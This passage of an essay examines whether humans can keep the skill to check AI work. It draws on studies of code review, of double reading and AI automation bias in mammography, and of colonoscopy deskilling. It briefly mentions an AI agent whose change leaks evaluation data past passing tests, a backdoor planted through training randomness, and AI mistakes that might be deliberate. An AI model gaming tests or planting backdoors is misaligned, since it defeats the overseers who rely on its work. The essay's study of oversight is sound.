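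The 5,600 lines of definitions are a fair test of how far the worry applies. Group theorists know what the sporadic groups are because they have spent years proving things about them, and fewer people will do that if AI does the proving. But part of the check can still be bounded. The size of each sporadic group is known, so a checker could ask for a Lean proof that each definition gives a group of the right size. That would catch many mistakes, and a group theorist who had not proved a theorem in ten years could ask for it as well as anyone.

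## Programmers reviewing code

Programmers can check much of their work by running it. An automated test gives a piece of code an input and compares the output with an answer that somebody wrote in advance. This is an external check, like a formal proof checker, and a product manager can read the result as well as an engineer can. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose an AI agent speeds up the code that loads training data, but accidentally lets in some of the examples reserved for evaluating the model. The function still returns examples in the right format, so every test passes, and the model's evaluation scores go up because it has trained on some of the evaluation examples. A reviewer will catch this only by checking where the examples come from.

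Many software projects have a second person read each change before it joins the shared code. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure at two large open-source projects, Qt and OpenStack. A programmer uploads a proposed change, reviewers comment on it and score it from −2 to +2, and the programmer revises it until the reviewers are satisfied. Each reviewer has to work out what the change is meant to do, whether it does that, and what else in the program it might break.

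Working out what the program is meant to do can be the hard part of reviewing code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise coding agents. One gave the example of asking an agent for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write code for exactly those three stops, when the program needed a setting for how long to stop. That code would pass a test based on the wording of the request.

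### Experience and accuracy

Thirty hired developers reviewed the code of a small web application that had seven known security holes, such as places where an attacker could enter database commands into a form. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Those who reported more real holes also reported more false ones, so some of the reviewers who seemed better may just have been more willing to report problems. Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience. Years of experience are also a poor measure of recent practice, since a developer with fifteen years of experience may not have written any web code for months.

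Reviewers also miss faults they are able to recognise. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which several developers overlooked a common and easily spotted vulnerability, while many in a second group found it after being told that the change contained one. In a similar experiment with 150 participants, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve on that, even when the checklist was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the change.

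Nobody learns computer security from one sentence of instructions, so many of these reviewers must have already had the knowledge and not been using it. The instruction may also have made them more willing to object in general, which we can't tell from the hit rate alone. The result is somewhat encouraging for a company whose engineers review AI agents' work, because it is easy to tell reviewers what to look for. But the company has to know what that is, and most people would not think to look for Leike's example of a backdoor planted purely through the randomness used in training.

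Practice at the particular kind of review may matter more than general experience. In an online review task with 146 participants, how often people reviewed code and how much attention they paid to security when writing it were both factors in whether they noticed that a program failed to check its input properly. In the Chromium browser project, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in reviews of earlier security fixes. That analysis covered more than 159,000 code reviews, but it shows only correlations. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, presumably because risky code attracts reviewers.

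### Writing a module and reviewing it

The study of Qt and OpenStack comes closest to separating practice at writing code from practice at reviewing it. Thongtanunam and colleagues looked at six releases and some 2,300 modules (directories of related code) in which every change had gone through review. For the six months before each release, they calculated each developer's share of the writing and of the reviewing in each module. A developer's share of the writing is the fraction of the module's changes that they wrote. In the simpler of two versions of the reviewing share, a change's reviewers split the credit for it equally. If a module had 100 changes, and a developer wrote 3 of them and was one of two reviewers on another 50, that developer did 3% of the writing and 25% of the reviewing. A share above 5% made a developer a major author or a major reviewer of that module.

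Between 67% and 86% of the people who contributed to a module had written none of its changes, but they had helped review 21% to 39% of them. Earlier research had linked bugs to modules with many minor authors, which suggests that people who rarely write a piece of code look after it badly. But between 13% and 58% of those minor authors were major reviewers. Modules with no bugs after release tended to have many people who wrote little and reviewed a lot, while modules with bugs tended to have many who did little of either. The link between bugs and people who did little of either held after allowing for other known causes of bugs, such as the module's size and how much of it had changed. Summarizing the work, Thongtanunam (2016) writes that reviewing expertise reverses the relationship between authoring expertise and software quality.

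So people can apparently look after code well when they have hardly written any of it in the past six months. This doesn't show whether they could stop writing code altogether. Someone who wrote nothing in one module may have written a great deal in another, and between 18% and 50% of those who only reviewed a module were core members of the project. The outcome measured was also bugs in a module, not the faults a particular reviewer caught or missed. A module may have few bugs because its reviewers found them, or because good programmers wrote it and made few mistakes.

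Reviewers seem to get to know a piece of code quickly. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird used software to classify about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects as useful or not, based on signs such as whether the code's author then changed the lines in question. The share of useful comments rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. According to Microsoft researchers quoted on the blog Entropic Thoughts, programmers whose code was reviewed found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. By the fourth, reviewers had reached the project's long-term average.

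If that is right, a handful of careful reviews may restore some of what an out-of-practice engineer has lost. But a comment can be useful without identifying a fault. Bosu and colleagues also had seven developers rate 145 comments on their own changes, and most of the comments had nothing to do with whether the code worked. This measure doesn't count missed bugs, so a reviewer whose only comment is a helpful remark about a variable's name would get a perfect score even if they missed a serious bug.

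### Learning a library with and without AI

All of those reviewers presumably learned to program by writing programs. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when AI writes some of the code while people are still learning, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

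Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It had questions about concepts, what a piece of code does and errors in code, but none required writing code. The quiz is therefore more relevant to checking than the exam in the school mathematics experiment that Osano relies on.

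The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%.) The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster. The people without AI did better at every level of experience. Their lead was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive.

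The researchers think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant met three errors without AI and one with it. Many were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding the Trio library. For example, Python issues a warning if a program sets up work to run later and then never waits for it. Fixing that requires learning how Trio handles waiting, which the quiz asked about.

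Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
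| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code along with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood this style of programming would find it easier to ask a good conceptual question, and would probably do better on the quiz anyway. Still, the two people with the best scores let the AI write their code, and those who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. The lowest scores came from people who had the assistant do their checking. So the effort to understand probably matters more than the typing.

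Shen and Tamkin describe the lower scores as an "erosion" of skills, but nobody in the experiment had known Trio beforehand, so they had no Trio skills to lose. The experiment measured never-skilling on a small scale. In a session of about an hour, experienced programmers learned less about a new library when AI did some of the work. The experiment doesn't show whether, or how fast, an engineer who mastered Trio two years ago and has since left it to AI agents would lose the ability to debug Trio programs.

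Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied how well people understood an existing program rather than a new library. They had 15 graduate students in computer science add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. Each student spent up to half an hour on one feature without AI, then up to half an hour on a comparable one with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The students passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests with Copilot, compared with 4.2 without it. After each feature, they answered questions about the application, such as which function to look in for a certain bug, or what would happen if somebody removed a block of code. They scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

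With only fifteen students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in understanding. But the Copilot task always came second, after the students had already spent time in the same application, so one would have expected their scores to rise. One student pasted in Copilot's first solution, passed all 13 tests and got 5 out of 15 on the questions. After writing some of the code, the students who understood the application better went back to look at the code nearly five times as often as the others. As with Shen and Tamkin's groups, this may improve understanding or may just be a habit of people who understand more.

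A programmer who got a change to pass its tests used to understand at least that part of the program, so a reviewer with doubts could ask them about it. If an AI wrote the change and the programmer can't explain it, the reviewer has nobody to ask, even though the tests pass.

### Does reviewing count as practice?

Programmers disagree about whether someone can stay a good reviewer without writing code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to label a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads on code review, and built a causal theory from the arguments in them. One claim is that reviewing depends on coding. As one programmer asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Another is that people learn to review by reviewing, because going through AI-written changes "develops a critical eye for subtle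 bugs". These are opinions, some possibly written by AI, and Agarwal and colleagues offer them as hypotheses to test.

Both could be true, because reviewing and writing may maintain different kinds of knowledge. The Qt, OpenStack and Microsoft results suggest that reviewing teaches people about a particular body of code. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people learn how a tool fails by using it and running into its failures. Reviewers get much less of that experience, since a programmer who makes a mistake often finds out within minutes, when the program crashes, while a reviewer who approves one may not find out for months, if ever.

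None of these studies compares reviewers who still write code with reviewers who have stopped. A software company could plant errors among ordinary changes, as in the test suggested for mathematicians who leave research. It could then compare d′ for engineers who review equally often but differ in how much code they have written by hand in the past six months. Project records alone no longer reliably show how much code an engineer has written by hand, since an agent may have written a change under the engineer's name, but the agents' logs would help.

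On either view, reviewing keeps people in practice only if they read carefully. In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues analysed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked at the change was the one who had asked the agent for it. If that counts as independent review, agents' work gets more scrutiny than people's; otherwise it gets less.

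In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, some skimmed the code, and some took passing tests as proof that it was right. Others read all of it. One developer, who approved every line, said that people in meetings make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code works. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so these habits may not be typical.

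Reading every line of code isn't always enough to check it. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Dhanorkar and colleagues treat this kind of trust as a sign of automation bias. It looks at least as much like missing knowledge, because the developer would have been no better at recognizing bad Go if they hadn't known an AI wrote the code. Another developer spent quite a while working out the agent's code before changing something as small as a font size. This developer had a different problem, having lost track of the code, and an explanation from the agent might have fixed it.

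*Hedwig* (2026) includes a survey of 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 named their own declining understanding of the code. The survey asked about concerns, so it can't show how much understanding they have lost.

### Handing over the review as well

Developers increasingly have agents do the reviewing too. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers delegate review to other agents more extensively than any other part of supervising agents. One developer has an advisor agent criticise the code and send it back to the agent that wrote it until the advisor has no more criticisms. Some people read the code themselves after several such rounds, reasoning that "agents and humans catch different types of errors". When an agent writes the criticisms, a person may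 still have to judge whether they are right.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 research papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms were by human reviewers and some by AI. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI systems' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI systems' correct criticisms were more often important.

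About three quarters of the papers came with code, and the AI reviewers opened it. In one case, GPT-5.2 used the code to show that a paper described its method ambiguously. The scientist rating that criticism was impressed, and added that they did not regularly read the code because it would take a lot of time. The scientist may well have been able to check the code, but an expert who rates such a criticism without opening the code relies on the AI's account of it.

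Other criticisms were easier to check. An AI reviewer complained that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias in climate models, and the scientist pointed to the lines and the equation that corrected for it. Any patient reader could have found them. The most common complaint about the AI reviewers, in 54 comments, was that they didn't know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps those details internally and that nobody expects authors to share them. A reader couldn't have learned this from the paper, but a physicist who had left research a few years earlier would probably still know it.

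For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently rated the same criticisms, and they agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. That is not much higher than the 80% or so expected by chance, by the usual calculation, because most of the criticisms were correct. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that makes a smaller allowance for chance, and by that measure the agreement is almost perfect.

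One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives the same prompt to two different agents and is more confident when their answers are similar. But agreement between two agents is probably weaker evidence than agreement between two colleagues. Kim and colleagues studied reviews of papers by three AI models from different companies. When they paired criticisms of the same paper from two of the models, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same thing, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of the difference arises because the AI reviews were shorter, which leaves fewer pairs that don't match, but the models still tended to notice the same things.

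## Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening programmes in Europe also rely on agreement between two checkers, but many hide the first checker's decision from the second. A reader has no test to run on a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast. The reader looks at the images, often for less than a minute, and decides whether to recall the woman for further examination. Biopsies later show which of the recalled women have cancer, and most missed cancers come to light within a few years. Researchers can therefore calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates from routine screening, which nobody has managed to do for checking proofs or code.

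England requires each of these readers to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so being out of practice can't explain most of their mistakes.

### What a second reading adds

In England, two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, examine every woman's mammograms. If they agree, the programme follows their decision. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that had no arbitration and recalled any woman whom either reader wanted to recall. This makes the second reader's contribution easy to see.

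Two radiologists read each of 99,013 examinations, neither knowing the other's decision. They came from a group of thirteen who each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 162 cancers that screening had missed. A separate review found six more, bringing the total of known cancers to 866.

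| | First reader alone | Both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 |
| Hit rate | 71% | 81% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Recalling a woman whenever either reader suspects cancer is bound to raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. But d′ also rises modestly, so the pair is better at telling cancer from healthy tissue and isn't just recalling more women. The second reader raised six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer found, while the first raised fewer than four for each cancer found. The extra cancers also tended to be less aggressive, and some might never have harmed the women who had them.

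The first readers missed 250 of the known cancers, and the second readers caught 82 of those, or about a third. If the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, the second reader should have caught about 71% of them, the same share as the first reader caught of all cancers. Some of the 250 had probably not grown large enough to see, and others were hard for anybody to spot. So even two people who work separately miss many of the same cancers. But the 82 catches show that a skilled reader in full practice regularly misses things that a colleague with the same training can see.

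### Seeing the first reader's decision

Some English screening centres show the second reader the first reader's decision, and others hide it. Where it is hidden, the software shows only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres.

When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader decided against recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women, whether or not they could see that decision. Some second readers apparently followed a colleague's decision to recall, but there was no sign that a decision not to recall reassured them.

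At most centres, a case skips arbitration if the second reader agrees with a recall, so agreeing out of caution can do harm. Across all screenings, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of recalls when they could not see the first reader's decision and 33.0% when they could. If seeing the decision caused all of that difference, about 2,200 women in the study missed an arbitration that might have spared them further tests. After arbitration, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer at the centres that hid decisions, compared with 20.6% at the others, and the share of cancers found was practically the same.

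Most centres either nearly always hid the first reader's decision from the second reader or nearly always showed it, so this largely compares one set of centres with another. Their readers may differ, and so may the women they screen. First readers have nobody else's decision to copy, yet they recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader could not see their decision and 5.35% when the second reader could, which hints at such a difference. Perhaps first readers are more cautious when they know a colleague will look at their decision, or perhaps the centres that hide decisions have better readers. In the six centres that did some of each, recalls were also less common when the decision was hidden.

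Better readers would explain the overall recall rates more easily than the pattern in the second readers' decisions. If the second readers at some centres were just stricter about whom they recalled, they should have recalled fewer women whatever the first reader had decided, but they recalled fewer only when the first reader had chosen recall. The first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, presumably the clearer cases, so the second readers should have agreed with those recalls more often, but they agreed less often. The influence is therefore probably real, but its effect on the women's outcomes is much less certain.

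An earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues describe, found a larger effect in the opposite direction. When a single objection was enough for recall, screening caught 83% of cancers if the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 76% if they could. Seeing that the first reader had not objected seems to have reassured the second readers.

The first reader's experience may also matter. In a Scottish service with eleven readers, second readers could choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. They agreed with the first reader more often when that reader was the more experienced of the two, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023). Pairs who agreed more often did not find fewer cancers, but some pairs had read so few cases together that the study could easily have missed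 a difference. The records also don't show whether a second reader had looked at the first opinion.

### Reading again or checking

A second reader who cannot see the first reader's decision makes their own diagnosis, and the programme compares the two. This isn't verification in the sense used so far. All the safety comes from having two people who can each do the whole job. A second reader who sees "recall" on the screen instead judges whether a colleague's decision is reasonable, and it can seem reasonable even if they would have decided differently on their own.

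Breast screening can do every reading twice because each one is quick. A second reading takes about as long as the first, which puts it in the middle of Wei's scale of how hard tasks are to check. The engineer reviewing an AI agent's change would need days to write a second version, and a company that required one would lose most of what it gained by using the agent. Arbitration is closer to the engineer's position, since the arbiter usually sees two opinions and judges between them. Scottish arbiters need at least two years' experience, so the programme evidently doesn't consider arbitration easier than reading.

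### When the other reader is an AI

Radiologists increasingly read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when those marks are wrong. Ten readers from the English programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial system that marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

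The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It failed to mark the cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it, and it marked something in 14 of the 20 women who did not. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Six weeks earlier, the same people had found many of those cancers in the same images. They missed them when the software showed nothing there, though nobody had lost any skill in the meantime. This is much stronger evidence of automation bias than anything in the interviews with programmers, because the earlier reading shows what each reader could do alone.

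Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, their gaze paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one pause. Losing that pause may sometimes have made readers miss the cancer, but it seems at least as likely that they often looked at it, as they had before, and dismissed it because the software hadn't flagged it. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often their gaze landed on the tumour.

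The readers did better with the AI on healthy women it had wrongly marked. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly did not recall, rose from 21% to 39%. Oddly, the software's false alarms led to fewer false alarms from the readers. These were hard cases, since most readers had wanted to recall the women without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of them, a normal mammogram where the AI's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman without AI, and only two with it. They may have found a score of 35 out of 100 reassuringly low. If so, they were deferring to the AI here as well, but this time it improved their decisions.

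Another explanation is that readers were less inclined to recall anyone the second time. The experiment can't rule this out, because every reader did the round without AI first and no group read the cases twice without it. But the readers' eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong, which is evidence against this explanation. The readers also had little experience of working with AI. Over time, they might have learned what the system tends to miss, or come to trust it more.

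Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists at each level of experience classified correctly.

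| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital whose AI is usually right could therefore watch its radiologists for months without noticing which of them could manage on their own. The groups differed clearly only when the AI was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half the cases wrong. Deference and skill are therefore less separate than they seemed in the engineer's case. Radiologists whose skill has faded might defer more because they are less sure of their own readings. This is a guess, though, because Dratsch and colleagues measured experience, not recent practice.

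Even readers who interpret an image correctly can act on an AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, the AI's risk estimate was sometimes wrong. Among the cases where it was wrong but the trainees chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still followed the AI's mistake in 19.4% when deciding what to do next.

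### Does it help to read first?

The obvious safeguard is to make readers commit to an opinion before they see the AI's, but an experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, gives it surprisingly little support. Pesapane himself recommends it to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calling it "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer".

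Six breast radiologists, two from each of three experience levels, read 200 mammograms alone and then again with AI at least a month later. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when readers saw the AI's advice first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own reading first, they switched from a correct answer to the altered one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

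The comparison isn't quite fair to reading first. Radiologists often differ by one category, so some who saw the advice first would have given the wrong answer without it. Everyone counted in the second figure, however, had been right before seeing the advice. With only six readers, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit, but a safeguard that worked well should have produced a gap of more than four cases. The most experienced pair followed the altered advice somewhat less often than the least experienced pair, at 30.0% against 41.7% when the advice came first, and 28.3% against 38.3% when it came second.

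The first reading had no consequences in this experiment. The radiologists formed an opinion, saw that the AI disagreed, and could change their minds without anyone else seeing the disagreement. In double reading, a second reader who cannot see the first decision commits to an answer, and somebody else decides if the two differ. The protection probably comes from arbitration at least as much as from the order of reading. A hospital could use the same safeguards with AI by recording the radiologist's reading before showing the software's, and sending every disagreement to another person. The Milan researchers recommend recording the first impression and using disagreements for teaching.

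Adding heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. This helped more than reading first did. However, the radiologists always used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. Half the women in the test had cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so none of these rates are estimates for ordinary screening.

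### Better on average, worse as a check

In ordinary screening, AI seems to help. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and no increase in false alarms.

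The number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between one screening and the next, is a better test of whether radiologists overlook what the AI misses than the number of cancers found at screening. In the trial's final results, summarised in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. AI-supported reading was therefore no worse, and may have been a little better. This is the strongest evidence on AI in breast screening because it comes from a randomised trial with ordinary patients.

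It is also compatible with Taib's result. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 85 of the cancers. Reading alone, a radiologist would find 71 of the 100 and, at the same rate, about 11 of the 15 that the AI misses. With the AI, suppose the radiologist finds 90% of the marked cancers but only 39% of the others. The total rises to about 82, even though the radiologist is now much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, finding only about 6 of the 15 cancers it misses. The only women worse off are the five or so whose cancers the radiologist would have caught without the AI.

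The total matters most for a screening programme, but someone supervising an AI system whose mistakes might be serious, or deliberate, cares much more about those 15. A 2025 eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that AI improved readers' accuracy and led them to spend more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This search pattern is efficient as long as the cancer is in one of the suspicious areas.

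AI may help less specialised readers most. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes an American study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. With AI, the generalists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, close to the specialists' 4.76 with the same system. These rates might suggest that a person with ordinary training plus AI can judge a mammogram as well as an expert.

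The hospitals also added a review by a breast specialist for cases where the AI scored an examination as suspicious but the radiologist had not recalled the woman, so some of the extra cancers may have been found because of the specialists. An earlier conference abstract on the same system, *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, shows that the comparison was between examinations before and after the hospitals introduced the system, without random assignment. The lead author works for the company that sells the system, and the researchers had no data on interval cancers. Having a specialist review cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree is sensible and similar to arbitration, but it still depends on having specialists.

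### How much practice a reader needs

Everyone discussed so far was in practice, but some readers get much more practice than others. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), a study from England, compared 759 readers who together had examined 6.1 million women's mammograms over three years. It counted only first readings, so that nobody could have copied a colleague.

| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
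|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers with less practice found as many cancers as the others but raised more false alarms, so their d′ was lower. (Some 42% of the readers appear to fall short of the required 5,000, but up to 1,000 of those can be mammograms of women with symptoms, which the study left out.)

*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in Spain in which 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms and seven who did not were given the same 200 to read. The two groups caught about the same share of cancers, 85% and 84%, but the routine readers wrongly flagged 34% of healthy women and the others 44%, which works out at a d′ of about 1.4 against 1.1. The seven included trainees, so some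 were out of practice and others had never had much. Among the routine readers, accuracy did not differ significantly between those who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year and those who read fewer. This suggests that practice may matter most for people who read few mammograms, although 21 readers are too few to detect a small effect.

Long experience does not seem to make up for reading few mammograms now. AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance* describes a study by Rawashdeh and colleagues in which radiologists who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year did worse than those who read more, and did not necessarily improve over their careers. This result is discouraging for an engineer who wrote code for fifteen years and then stopped.

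Reading less may not be the cause of the decline. The English researchers point out that centres may give more work to their most accurate readers, and that people who read more have longer sessions, which may themselves reduce false alarms. A better test would follow the same readers through a period of less practice, which became possible during the pandemic. Lockdown sharply reduced routine breast screening in the UK, but readers continued to take PERFORMS, a standard test using sets of mammograms with known answers. *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test*, by Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues, compares their results from before, during and after lockdown. During lockdown, readers caught more cancers than usual on the test but also wrongly recalled more healthy women. Both rates returned towards normal afterwards.

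Readers recalled more of both the cancers and the healthy cases, which looks more like a greater readiness to recall than a loss of ability. However, the lockdown test used different mammograms, in which the cancers may have been more obvious and the healthy cases more confusing. Readers may also have been anxious for reasons unrelated to practice. Still, the change is in the same direction as in the studies of reading volume. Breast readers who get less practice seem to become more cautious, and send healthy women for unnecessary tests, before they start missing cancers.

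But doubt protects a woman only if it leads the reader to recall her. An unsure reader with nothing else to go on recalls her, but may well send her home if the AI has found nothing suspicious. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists classified four in five mammograms wrongly when the AI misled them, which suggests that this is a serious possibility. No study has yet compared readers with high and low recent practice on the cancers that an AI misses. None of these readers had worked with AI for months and then had to do without it, as the doctors in the colonoscopy studies did.

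Low-volume readers may also miss more cancers without this showing up in the studies. In the English data, the second reader caught about one cancer per 1,000 women that a reader of 2,000 mammograms a year had missed, and half as many for a reader of 15,000. The researchers warn that the way centres pair readers and settle disagreements could distort this. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, explain that hit rates are hard to measure in low-volume readers because screening finds only three to five cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who reads 500 mammograms a year might see two. They suggest mixing mammograms with known cancers into the ordinary workload. These would be seeded errors, like the faults a software company could plant among its code changes, and they would test whether such readers can still recognise cancer and give them some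 practice at it.

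## Doctors finding polyps after AI is switched off

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland installed AI software that looks for polyps during colonoscopies. They were taking part in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so their doctors kept doing colonoscopies both with and without it. Researchers could therefore measure how experienced doctors perform without AI after getting used to it, which none of the mammography studies did.

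During a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so clinics use the rate to judge how well a doctor inspects the bowel. The AI software marks areas on the screen that resemble polyps.

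*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when working without it afterwards.

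Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call this study the "most discussed field evidence" on deskilling. Medicine has almost no other evidence of this kind. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that doctors get worse after using AI and found only this study.

### How certain the drop is

The rate fell by 6.05 percentage points. If every colonoscopy counts as a separate piece of evidence, the uncertainty is easy to work out:

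standard error = √(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.0229

95% interval = 0.0605 ± 1.96 × 0.0229, or about 1.6 to 10.5 points

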